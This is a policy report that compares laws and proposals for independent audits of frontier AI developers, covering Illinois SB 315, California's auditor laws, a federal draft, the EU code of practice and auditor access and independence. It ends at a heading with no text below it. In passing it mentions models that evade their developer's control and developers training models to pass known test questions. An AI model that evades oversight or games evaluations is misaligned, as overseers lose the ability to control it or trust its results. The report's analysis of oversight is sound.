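The Commission also issued preliminary findings against Stripchat and three other adult sites, criticising their risk assessments and their practice of letting users simply declare that they were adults. Stripchat can still contest the findings, and its audit may have covered a different period. If the findings stand, the Commission will have found Stripchat's risk assessment inadequate, even though Stripchat was the only platform to receive a fully positive audit opinion in 2025.

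## What do laws on frontier AI audits require?

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The company chooses and pays its own auditor, as with platform audits in the EU. California and New York regulate the same developers but do not require them to hire an auditor.

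### Who needs an audit, and when

The audit requirement applies to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including their affiliates' revenue. A start-up that exceeds the computing threshold but has only $100 million in revenue does not need an audit, though it must publish some basic facts about each release.

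DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) explains that a company does not need to do a minimum amount of business in Illinois to qualify. From January 2027, a large developer must file a disclosure statement and pay a fee to offer its models in the state.

The audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. The developer must then hire an auditor every year, but the act sets no deadline for completing the audit. Illinois also starts to require safety frameworks on 1 January 2028, so the first auditors may have only a short period of compliance to examine.

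### Compliance or the truth of the risk assessment

The auditor checks whether the developer complied with Section 10 of the act. Under that section, a large developer must:

- publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year;
- publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a new model;
- send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models, normally every three months;
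- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework.

An auditor can check much of this from dated documents. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, such as testing for dangerous capabilities, protecting model weights and responding to incidents. But the act does not define an adequate approach to any of them. A developer that promises ten tests before each release and runs all ten has kept its promise, even if 30 tests were needed to find the danger.

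The ban on misleading statements brings the auditor closer to judging whether the risk assessment is true. If a developer claims that a risk is low when its own test results suggest otherwise, the auditor should presumably report a violation. However, the ban does not cover reasonable statements made in good faith, so the auditor has no duty to contradict a developer that honestly and reasonably underestimates a danger.

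Section 17 lets a developer comply with an equivalent federal law instead of the Illinois one, if the federal law requires independent audits "of its assessment of catastrophic risks". This suggests that the drafters expected Illinois audits to cover those assessments too. But the audit provision refers only to compliance, so a cautious auditor would probably review only that.

The act's definition of catastrophic risk also limits the audit. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of these:

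- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight;
- a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

The earlier example of an attack on a power grid may fall outside this definition, because criminals direct the attack and the model only helps them. An auditor could reasonably conclude that the act does not require them to examine that threat model, even though the attack might black out a city.

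In June 2026, Anthropic published a proposed rule that would address the risk assessment more directly. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes the proposal. An independent evaluator would have to publish a review of the developer's latest risk report, covering the adequacy of its information, the rigour of its analysis, its redactions, and any key claims the evaluator disagrees with. METR already does much the same in its voluntary reviews. Illinois law does not require auditors to do this, though they may.

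### What the auditor may see

From 2028, an auditor in Illinois will have a legal right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. METR saw the redacted passages of Anthropic's reports only because Anthropic agreed to show them.

The right is still narrower than a British company auditor's, because the Illinois act refers only to materials. It does not expressly let the auditor interview staff, demand explanations or run new tests on a model. It also does not specify who decides which materials are reasonably necessary. If an auditor asked for the messages in which staff discussed a worrying test result, and the developer replied that the final test report was enough, the UK's Companies Act would let the auditor decide. The Illinois act provides no procedure for settling such a disagreement.

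Employees may also hesitate to approach the auditor. The act protects safety staff who report serious dangers or violations to state officials, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The list does not include auditors, so an employee who tells an auditor about a suppressed test result would have to look to other laws for protection.

A developer may impose security conditions on the auditor to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. It can require the auditor to work on the developer's premises and keep information confidential, and it can forbid the auditor to take notes, make copies or remove documents.

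Some of these conditions are sensible, since an auditor's laptop containing security plans would attract thieves. The restriction on notes is harder to reconcile with auditing, because without working papers nobody can later check whether the evidence supported the auditor's conclusions.

The act does not list withholding a document from the auditor as a separate violation, but the state's attorney general could argue that an audit without essential evidence is not the independent audit the law requires. The ban on misleading statements probably covers lies to the auditor about catastrophic risk, because it is not limited to published statements. Only the company would pay the fine, whereas in Britain a person who lies to a company's auditor can go to prison.

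### Who may do the audit

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results.

The act does not define "financial interest". An auditor that owned shares in the developer would clearly fail the test, but it is less certain that a firm earning $20 million a year from consulting for the developer would. Arthur Andersen had this kind of arrangement with Enron. The act also does not limit how many years an auditor can keep a client, require a waiting period before the auditor's staff can take jobs with the developer, or require independent directors to choose the auditor.

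It does require the audit report to disclose any conflicts of interest among the auditor's staff. The public will probably see these disclosures, because a developer can redact the report only for reasons such as trade secrets and security. By contrast, under the PCAOB's rules, auditors of US companies make such disclosures only to the client's directors.

The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety. A specialist group such as METR could qualify, as could an accounting firm that hired such experts.

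The act does not provide for anyone to license or inspect these auditors, and its fines for audit failures apply only to developers. A developer could perhaps sue its auditor for careless work, but is unlikely to do so if the auditor was too lenient.

### "Generally accepted auditing standards"

Illinois requires AI auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" without naming any. In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" normally means the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' standards for auditing unlisted companies. They require an auditor to plan the work, gather enough evidence, keep records and remain sceptical. They were written for audits of financial statements, so an AI auditor could follow them only loosely.

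The institute's attestation standards are a better fit. Accountants use them to examine other kinds of claims, including a company's claim that it has complied with a law. An auditor could use them to check, for example, whether a developer reviewed its safeguards before each release. The auditor would select some releases, find the dated record of each review, and ask who took part and what they had read.

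But an auditor cannot use these standards to judge whether the safeguards were good enough. The same problem arises if the developer promises in its framework to do "thorough" testing of whether its model can help with biological weapons. No accepted standard defines how many attempts, how much extra training or which experts a thorough test requires. Auditors will probably either use the developer's definition, as many auditors of online platforms did, or rely on their own judgment.

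The California Chamber of Commerce raised a similar objection to AB 1405, the state's bill on AI auditors, according to Citizen Portal's summary of a committee hearing. It called the bill premature because there were no objective standards for AI audits, and warned that a registry of auditors without clear standards would create distrust. The lack of standards is a good reason to write them but a weaker reason to delay, since US accountants audited companies long before the PCAOB existed.

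### A report without a grade

The auditor's report must include:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for improvement;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff the responsibility and power to carry them out;
- the people who did the audit, any conflicts of interest, and how the auditor manages them;
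- the methods used and the kind of information reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

The act does not provide for graded opinions or define "material deviation" and "substantial compliance". Suppose a developer kept every promise in its framework except that it released a model before finishing its tests for biological weapons. One auditor might conclude that the developer had substantially complied, with one material deviation, while another might think the missing tests were so important that it had not. Financial auditors face the same choice between a qualified and an adverse opinion, but they have written criteria for deciding whether a problem is pervasive.

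The act also doesn't provide for an auditor who lacks enough evidence to reach a conclusion. The auditor could mention a refusal to provide records when describing the information it reviewed, but a reader might easily miss it there. The requirement to follow auditing standards could still lead auditors to give graded opinions, since the accountants' attestation standards provide for qualified opinions, adverse opinions and disclaimers. However, an auditor from another profession might not feel bound to use those standards.

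The section on internal controls could be the most useful part of the report. DLA Piper notes that the act does not define "internal controls", but the act's reference to senior staff gives the auditor something practical to investigate. If the framework lets the head of safety block a release, for example, the auditor can look for times when that person objected and find out what happened next.

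### What the public and the state receive

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish it with "appropriate redactions", along with a high-level summary of the findings. It must also send the redacted version to the attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security.

The developer decides what to redact. It may remove what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. The auditor has no stated right to object, and nobody has to review the redactions the way METR reviewed those in Anthropic's sabotage reports.

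DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. Officials can ask for the report, but the act gives them access only "with redactions". Another section exempts unredacted copies held by the state from freedom of information requests, so the legislature must have expected officials to obtain some. A developer might hand one over voluntarily, or the attorney general might demand it during a lawsuit. The developer has to keep an unredacted copy for as long as it has a frontier model in use, plus five years, so a copy should still exist if officials seek one.

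Illinois's arrangement is weaker than the EU's rules for platforms, which give regulators the full audit report. An Illinois official who suspects that a developer has redacted an embarrassing finding may need to start a legal dispute to find out.

### What happens after a bad report

A bad audit report does not stop a developer from releasing a model, and the developer does not have to accept or answer the auditor's recommendations, though an online platform in the EU must respond to its auditor's within a month. A bad report may give the attorney general a reason to sue, because a developer that fails to follow its own framework has broken the law.

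The fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a developer that only just meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The EU could fine an online platform with the same revenue up to $30 million. Only the attorney general can bring a case in Illinois, so someone harmed by a model cannot sue under the act.

Skipping the audit is also a violation. A developer expecting a terrible report might prefer to skip the audit and pay a $1 million fine, although doing so would attract attention and risk a larger fine the next year.

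### California's rules for AI auditors

California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, but neither requires developers to hire one. In 2024, the legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required yearly audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

*SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026) gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors that the agency recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. The companies they assess may pay them reasonable market rates, as long as payment does not depend on the result, but must not control them. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or removing an organisation for reasons such as false statements in its audit reports or poor record-keeping.

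Earlier versions of SB 813 gave developers a stronger reason to want a favourable review. A private body approved by the state would have certified AI models, and certification would have given the developer a defence in a lawsuit over an injury. A later draft reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, an audit that meets a recognised standard is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. Developers therefore gain less from being audited, but they are also less tempted to look for a lenient auditor.

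An earlier version of the law, from summer 2026, might also have helped fill the gap in standards. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a state commission would have written one standard for legal compliance and a higher one for safety. The commission would have included a representative of the state's accountancy board. The final law replaces it with working groups of AI engineers, safety experts and others, which will help the agency identify standards.

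The second law requires a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. After that, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or carry out a covered AI audit in the state without registering. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate it, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

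A registered auditor may not take on an audit if it has an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. This rule resembles the SEC's general test and is broader than the Illinois rule on financial interests. An early version of the bill would also have barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months after an audit, but the final law bars them from seeking or accepting a job with the client only while they are taking part in the audit.

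California will therefore be able to discipline auditors before it requires audits. Justine Gluck, an AI policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the laws were a first step and that she expected more auditing rules.

### The federal draft

In June 2026 two members of Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft goes further than Illinois, mainly because auditors would judge the quality of a developer's safety measures as well as the developer's compliance.

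Under the draft, the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, would license and oversee the auditors. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that large developers would need an audit twice a year, and that the director could ask for more. The auditors would assess whether a developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards were adequate to achieve "acceptable levels of mitigation of catastrophic risks", and then report to the director.

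To answer that question, an auditor would need some idea of how much risk is acceptable, because checking whether the developer had kept its promises would not be enough. If each auditor decided this alone, developers would look for the most tolerant one. The draft would also let the Secretary of Commerce make rules on minimum quality standards, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

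The draft could also block the Illinois audits before they begin. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that it would override state laws on AI model development for three years. If Congress passed it in that form before 2028, developers would probably argue that it had replaced the Illinois audit requirement. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the override drew opposition within Congress, including from Republican Chip Roy, who called it a "non-starter".

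### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It closely resembles the Illinois act but does not require audits (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*).

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models for systemic risks before release. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company can skip the outside testing if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if the company has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The second exception is practical while evaluators are scarce, but a company could abuse it by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept.

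These evaluators test the model but do not have to give an opinion on the company's overall risk assessment, so their work is more like a laboratory report than an audit opinion. However, companies that sign the code agree to give the EU's AI Office their own reports on each model, largely unredacted, which is more than Illinois officials can demand.

The rules that governments have already adopted compare as follows.

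| | Access | Independence | Verdict | Oversight of auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | All materials reasonably necessary, under the developer's security conditions | No financial interest in either direction; fee does not depend on the result | Whether the developer substantially complied; no grades | None |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | By agreement, because audits are voluntary | No interest or relationship likely to impair independence | Signed report to the developer | Register, investigations and removal |
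| New York RAISE Act | No audit required | – | – | – |
| EU code of practice | Adequate access to the model, information and time for testing | Independent evaluators, chosen by the developer | Test results; no overall opinion | None; the AI Office supervises developers |

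## What access and independence rules would an AI reviewer need?

Illinois law will entitle auditors to whatever materials they reasonably need, but it does not list any. A fuller mandate for reviewers of AI risk assessments would list the records they may see, the few things a developer may withhold, and the people who may not serve as reviewers. How much access the mandate should give depends on how much confidence readers want from the review.

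### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers. At each higher level, the auditor spends longer and relies less on the developer's word. The proposal's cost figures are rough estimates, and its dates for the top two levels depend on heavy investment soon after January 2026.

| Level | Length | Main access | Estimated cost | Ready |
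|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Requests to several versions of one system, with the option to switch off its filters; a few internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | By January 2026 |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | A partial view of the inner workings of key systems; safety documents, decision records, samples of training logs, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
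| AAL-3, high | Several years | The weights of every model; any system or decision; all relevant staff; continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access for several separate teams; short-notice inspections; tamper-evident records | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

For the developer that worries about attacks on power grids, an AAL-1 auditor could find that the model writes working attack code in standard tests, or that a promised filter fails. But the auditor would accept most of the developer's statements, so it could miss an ability that takes unusual skill to draw out, or a safety policy that staff ignore.

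An AAL-2 auditor could rerun some of the developer's tests to find out whether staff had reported only the reassuring results, and could check whether managers had followed their own release checklist. The auditor would probably still miss problems in systems outside the sample, secret training runs and skilled fraud.

At AAL-3, the auditor follows major decisions as the company makes them and reads internal messages about safety. Only very elaborate deception should succeed, such as several people colluding to tamper with the monitoring. AAL-4 is for readers who assume that the developer will cheat if it can. Brundage and colleagues suggest using it to check, for example, that the US and China are keeping to an agreement on AI safety. Even at this level, the auditors could miss a method of cheating that nobody had thought of.

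No published review clearly counts as AAL-2 yet. The closest is METR's investigation of how fast Anthropic is improving its models, published on 5 November 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October and had data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to three times.

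The length of METR's work and its access fit AAL-2, but METR was measuring the pace of research, not the quality of Anthropic's safeguards. An AAL-2 auditor would also rerun a sample of the company's own tests and check that the models under review are the ones customers use. Press accounts do not describe METR doing either, and they do not give an assurance level for the work.

### The records behind a risk assessment

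British company law names books, accounts and vouchers, and lets the auditor decide what further information is necessary. A mandate for AI reviewers could begin in the same way:

> The reviewer may at any time examine any record, model or system the reviewer thinks necessary for judging the risk assessment. The reviewer may run tests of its choice and question any employee or contractor in private.

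It could then list the main records, most of which Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to see. The findings in the last column are invented.

| Record | What it tests | What a reviewer of the power-grid developer might find |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation logs, including abandoned tests | Whether the reported results are complete | Staff ran four versions of a test and reported only the one in which the model failed to find a flaw |
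| Model versions without safeguards | How dangerous the model is if the filters fail | The public model refuses to write attack code, but the unfiltered one does it well |
| Current safeguard settings | Whether the tested system is the one on sale | The filters were stricter during the test |
| Compute records | Whether the list of models is complete | A large training run matches no model on the list |
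| Incident reports | Whether safeguards work outside tests | Users got past the filters 40 times in March |
| Rejected threat models | Whether staff dropped a serious danger | An early draft covered foreign intelligence services |
| Decision records | Whether managers followed the safety framework | The head of safety objected to the release |
| Staff interviews | Whether the documents match what people do | A tester had two days for work planned to take two weeks |

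Rejected threat models belong on the list because nobody can tell from a finished assessment what its authors considered and left out. The staff may have had a good reason to leave out foreign intelligence services, such as that they already have better tools. The reviewer can judge that reason only if someone wrote it down, so the mandate should also require developers to keep their drafts.

The reviewer also needs access to the whole company, not just its flagship product. The company may also run research models, early versions for business partners, and copies with looser filters for particular customers. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor could describe the flagship product accurately and still mislead readers about the company.

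Reviewers also need to keep their test questions secret from developers, because a developer that sees the questions can train its next model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to view, keep or train on the questions without the auditor's consent. They also suggest adding marked text to the questions so that auditors can later check whether a model has learned it.

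Interviews are of little use if employees are afraid to talk. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive company information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and that one said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account. Whoever is right, a mandate should establish that answering a reviewer's questions does not breach an employee's duty of confidentiality, and forbid the company from punishing anyone for answering.

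### What a developer could withhold

Some of these records would be dangerous or costly if they leaked. A rival could copy a training method, a thief could use a description of the company's security, and a terrorist could use the answer key to a test on biological weapons. These risks are mostly reasons to limit what a reviewer takes away or publishes, and they don't justify withholding the records from the reviewer entirely.

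Secure access on the developer's premises solves much of the problem. Reviewers can work on monitored company computers, and only some of them need to see the most sensitive files. Brundage and colleagues compare this to a company takeover, where a small "clean team" studies the target's confidential records but stays out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. Similarly, a biologist could examine the hazardous material and report a conclusion to the lead reviewer without sharing the dangerous details.

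Illinois lets a developer forbid its auditor from taking notes. A better rule would let reviewers keep working papers on the developer's premises, in a locked store that the developer cannot open. Someone could later check the reviewers' work without any secrets leaving the building.

Technology may eventually help developers and evaluators keep their confidential material from each other. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system from the non-profit OpenMined that keeps the model confidential from the evaluator and the evaluator's tests confidential from the developer. So far they have used it only on small models that are not in commercial use.

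Reviewers also have to protect what they learn. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), METR assigns information to six confidentiality levels, and only the researchers directly involved know about a developer's unreleased models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. These restrictions reduce the risk of leaks but leave fewer colleagues to notice a mistake.

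Anthropic and OpenAI have discussed stricter measures with evaluators. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*) that these included having company employees watch embedded evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. The first measure would make private interviews impossible. The second is reasonable for individuals, but hard on a field with so few experts.

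Trade secrets are the hardest access problem because they often overlap with evidence of risk. Anthropic normally withholds its models' architecture from METR because evaluators may also work for other companies. Clubic reports that Anthropic tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Under a proper mandate, the reviewer would decide when the stakes justify sharing them.

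Secrecy also limits what the public can check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful in its November report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would be "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment. McCandlish's argument is a fair reason to cut the public version, but a much weaker reason to keep the evidence from a second reviewer who is bound to secrecy.

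A developer should still be able to withhold confidential legal advice, as British companies can. The mandate should add that a test result does not become legal advice just because someone sent it to a lawyer.

Brundage and colleagues propose sending disputes over access to an independent mediator who can decide quickly. If a developer refuses access without good reason, they want the auditor to draw an adverse inference. They cite ISA 705 and AS 3105 as precedents, but their proposal seems to go further. Under both standards, the auditor reports that evidence is missing but does not assume it would have been bad.

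### Models and tests that nobody mentions

A right to see everything is of limited use to a reviewer who doesn't know what exists. During its November investigation, METR learned of three recent unreleased models and one from 2022. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR referred to them by "the codenames shared with us", which means Anthropic had told METR about them. There is no sign that Anthropic hid any others, but METR would have struggled to find out if it had.

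Financial auditors look for unrecorded debts by asking banks to list the company's loans and by checking payments made after the year end for bills that belonged in that year's accounts. An AI reviewer could similarly ask the cloud companies that rent chips to a developer how much computing power they supplied, and compare the total with the developer's records.

Suppose the suppliers confirm 100 million chip-hours for the year, and the developer's listed training runs, research and customer traffic account for 91 million. The other nine million may be idle time or poor record-keeping, but if training a dangerous model takes two million chip-hours, the gap is large enough to hide four such models. To rule out even one, the reviewer would have to account for enough of the missing chip-hours to bring the gap below two million, and check that the listed uses were genuine.

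Brundage and colleagues call this compute accounting and admit that it is technically difficult. At the lower assurance levels, auditors will probably have to trust the developer's figures.

A hidden test is harder to find than a hidden model, because staff need very little computing power to put a few thousand questions to a model. Some actions leave even less trace. Brundage and colleagues give the examples of switching off a safety feature and carrying a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.

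Reviewers can still look for gaps in other ways:

- They can pick log entries at random and ask what each one was for.
- They can compare public documents with internal ones. After comparing the two versions of Anthropic's August risk report, METR found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.
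- They can offer employees a protected way to report omissions, or even a reward.

Brundage and colleagues also recommend that auditors register their test plans before they see any results. Developers could do the same with their own safety tests, so that a registered test with no reported result would stand out. The mandate could say:

The developer must give the reviewer a complete list of its models and safety tests, including abandoned ones. A named executive must sign the list and is personally liable for knowingly leaving anything out.

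An internal audit team could keep this list up to date. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) examines how developers might organise such a team. But the team would work for the developer, so Brundage and colleagues would not count its checks as independent.

### Shares, fees and continued access

Many experts on frontier models own shares in a company that builds them, often because they used to work there. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares directly in the developer they audit. Other team members would only have to disclose their holdings, since excluding shareholders might leave too few qualified people. The SEC is stricter with accountants and bans everyone on the audit team from owning shares in the client.

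Former employees often cannot sell their shares quickly while a developer is privately owned. A stock market listing, which Anthropic was planning in November 2026, should eventually make selling easier. Until then, a shareholder could explain how a system works or run a narrow test, but should not help decide whether the risk is low.

Reviewers may also hope for a job with the developer. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) compares this to regulators who go to work for the firms they used to oversee. A waiting period before taking such a job would help, but it might put off people who expect to spend most of their careers in the industry.

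Limits on the share of a firm's fees that can come from one client are difficult to apply in such a small market. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's yearly fees is normally a threat to its independence. A specialist firm whose only clients were five frontier developers, each paying the same, would get 20% of its fees from each. To accept a $1 million audit under a 10% cap, a firm would need at least $10 million a year in fees.

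Large accounting firms could easily meet that cap, but they would have to hire or subcontract much of the technical expertise. A strict limit could therefore exclude the most capable reviewers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold. Rules could also require a specialist to publish the share of its income that comes from each developer.

Donations can create ties too. AVERI, the institute that Brundage founded to promote frontier AI auditing, had raised $7.5 million when it launched, some of it from employees of leading AI companies (The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*). Brundage says in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute plans some pilot audits, though it is not trying to become an auditor itself. AVERI would be wise to disclose, in each pilot audit, any donors who work for the company under review.

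A reviewer that takes no money from developers can still depend on their goodwill. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that the need for good working relationships had affected its pilot with AI companies. It let participants leave silently and challenged relatively few redactions. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment, but it stood by its conclusions.

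A legal right of access would have helped more than a ban on fees, since a developer could not then shut out a reviewer that had criticised it. METR does not charge fees, so a ban would not have changed any of this.

### Who should pay

Koivula and Tlaie see a precedent in German boiler inspection. After a brewery's steam boiler exploded in 1865 and killed one person, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first TÜV, one of the organisations that now inspect products from cars to medical devices.

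Frontier developers could likewise pay into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to their revenue, and the fund could pay the reviewers. No single developer could then reward a lenient review with a higher fee. But if developers jointly controlled the fund, they could still favour lenient reviewers, so a regulator should run it and choose who reviews whom. Auditors in the Gujarat experiment reported more honestly when central payment and random assignment were combined with repeat measurements.

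Random assignment works only if there are several qualified reviewers. With just two or three, the regulator could still set the terms and stop a developer from dismissing a reviewer it disliked. Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the developer to pay the reviewer at AAL-3 and above, and they wanted progress on new payment models by the end of 2026.

### A PCAOB for AI, or government examiners?

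The reviewers also need oversight. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit that would write standards, accredit and inspect auditors, and fine them or revoke their credentials. Government would approve the standards, and the non-profit could pay more than government salaries to attract experts. To protect it from political and industry pressure, Brundage and colleagues would let several governments appoint and remove board members, and give many seats to people from outside the AI and auditing industries. By contrast, a single agency, the SEC, can replace the PCAOB's board members at will.

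An AI overseer could also go further than PCAOB inspectors, who mainly read the auditor's records, by having a second auditor repeat part of the work with the same access as the first. Brundage and colleagues want policy researchers to study this method.

Governments could instead send in their own examiners. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared METR's embedded team to the examiners that regulators place inside the largest banks, while conceding that the parallel was imperfect. Bank examiners work for the regulator, and a bank cannot choose or remove them.

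They also have more people. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that METR's team will spend most of its time just keeping up with the documents (Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*).

Governments leave company audits to private firms partly because thousands of companies need one. Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, so government staff could realistically examine them all. But governments would struggle to match the industry's pay, and government bank examiners normally keep their findings confidential. Political leaders might also not want tough examiners. CNBC reports that President Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing".

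The best arrangement is probably private reviewers who publish their findings, with a government body that can enter the developer's premises and repeat their work. This costs more than either system alone, but the government body could catch reviewers who were too lenient, and a government that deferred to the developer would have to explain why it disagreed with a critical public review.

California may settle some of these questions first. Governor Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend by November 2026 whether the state should require embedded evaluators and set standards for an adequate AI audit, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

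### When someone sues the reviewer

A developer might sue a reviewer over an honest report that hurt its sales or share price. Even if the reviewer won, the legal costs could ruin a small organisation. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors will therefore refuse to examine the riskiest systems, which need outside scrutiny most.

They propose a limited "safe harbor" that would legally protect auditors who act in good faith, follow accepted practice and handle sensitive information properly. It would also stop developers from suspending the accounts of people doing legitimate safety tests. Developers could already promise much of this by contract.

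Too much legal protection would leave victims with nobody to sue. Suppose a reviewer carelessly approves the power-grid developer's safeguards, and criminals then use the model to cause a blackout costing $2 billion. If the law shields the developer because it passed the review, and the reviewer because it acted in good faith, the victims cannot recover their losses from either.

The law could avoid this by protecting reviewers from developers' lawsuits over honest criticism, while leaving the developer fully liable to victims. Reviewers should still face some penalty for careless work. American auditors became less likely to issue going-concern warnings after it became harder for investors to sue them.

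### The case that private audit would fail again

Scholl argues in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that a market in AI auditors would always put speed and low cost ahead of safety. His main example is the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and a bank that was refused the top rating went to a more compliant agency. The government certified the agencies, but any penalty for an inaccurate rating was years away, while a strict agency would lose business at once.

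Accountants have not always faced heavy penalties. Scholl notes that the accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of just $745,000, and that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left.

Scholl mainly criticises a proposal from the non-profit Fathom. Under that plan, developers could choose to have a licensed private body certify them, and would gain some protection from lawsuits in return. Fathom says the government could take away lax certifiers' licences.

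A stronger reply is that the rating agencies failed under rules that an AI mandate need not include. A bank could shop for a better rating because it chose and paid the agency. A regulator could have prevented this by assigning the agency and paying it from a common fund. Developers would have less reason to want a lenient reviewer if a good review gave them no legal protection. Without outside review, the public would have only the assessment of the developer, which has an even stronger interest in the result.

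This reply does not fully answer Scholl's point about delayed penalties. Investors found out within a few years which loans were bad, but a reviewer could underestimate the risk of an AI catastrophe for decades without one occurring. So an overseer would have to look for poor reviews by having other people repeat the work.

Repeating a reviewer's tests would expose misreported results, but it might not expose an overly reassuring conclusion drawn from accurate ones. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that test results are informative beyond the settings in which the tests took place. Two honest teams could therefore get the same results and still disagree about the risk.

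## What would each verdict on an AI risk assessment say?

A verdict is useful only if readers can tell exactly what the reviewer is claiming. An invented case can show how the four audit opinions might work for AI risk assessments.

Larkfield, a fictional frontier developer, reports that its new model gives novices, meaning people with no training in biology, little help towards a biological weapon and that the risk is low. The public version has filters that block dangerous questions about biology. Forty vetted laboratories use a research version with looser filters, because the public version's filters also block legitimate work.

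Larkfield's main evidence is an experiment with 800 novices, who tried harmless planning tasks that resemble parts of making a weapon. Of the 400 who could use the public version, 17% succeeded, compared with 15% of the 400 who had only the internet. Larkfield repeated the experiment with the research version and got similar results. In its safety framework, Larkfield defines "little help" as an increase of no more than ten percentage points.

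### The questions behind the verdict

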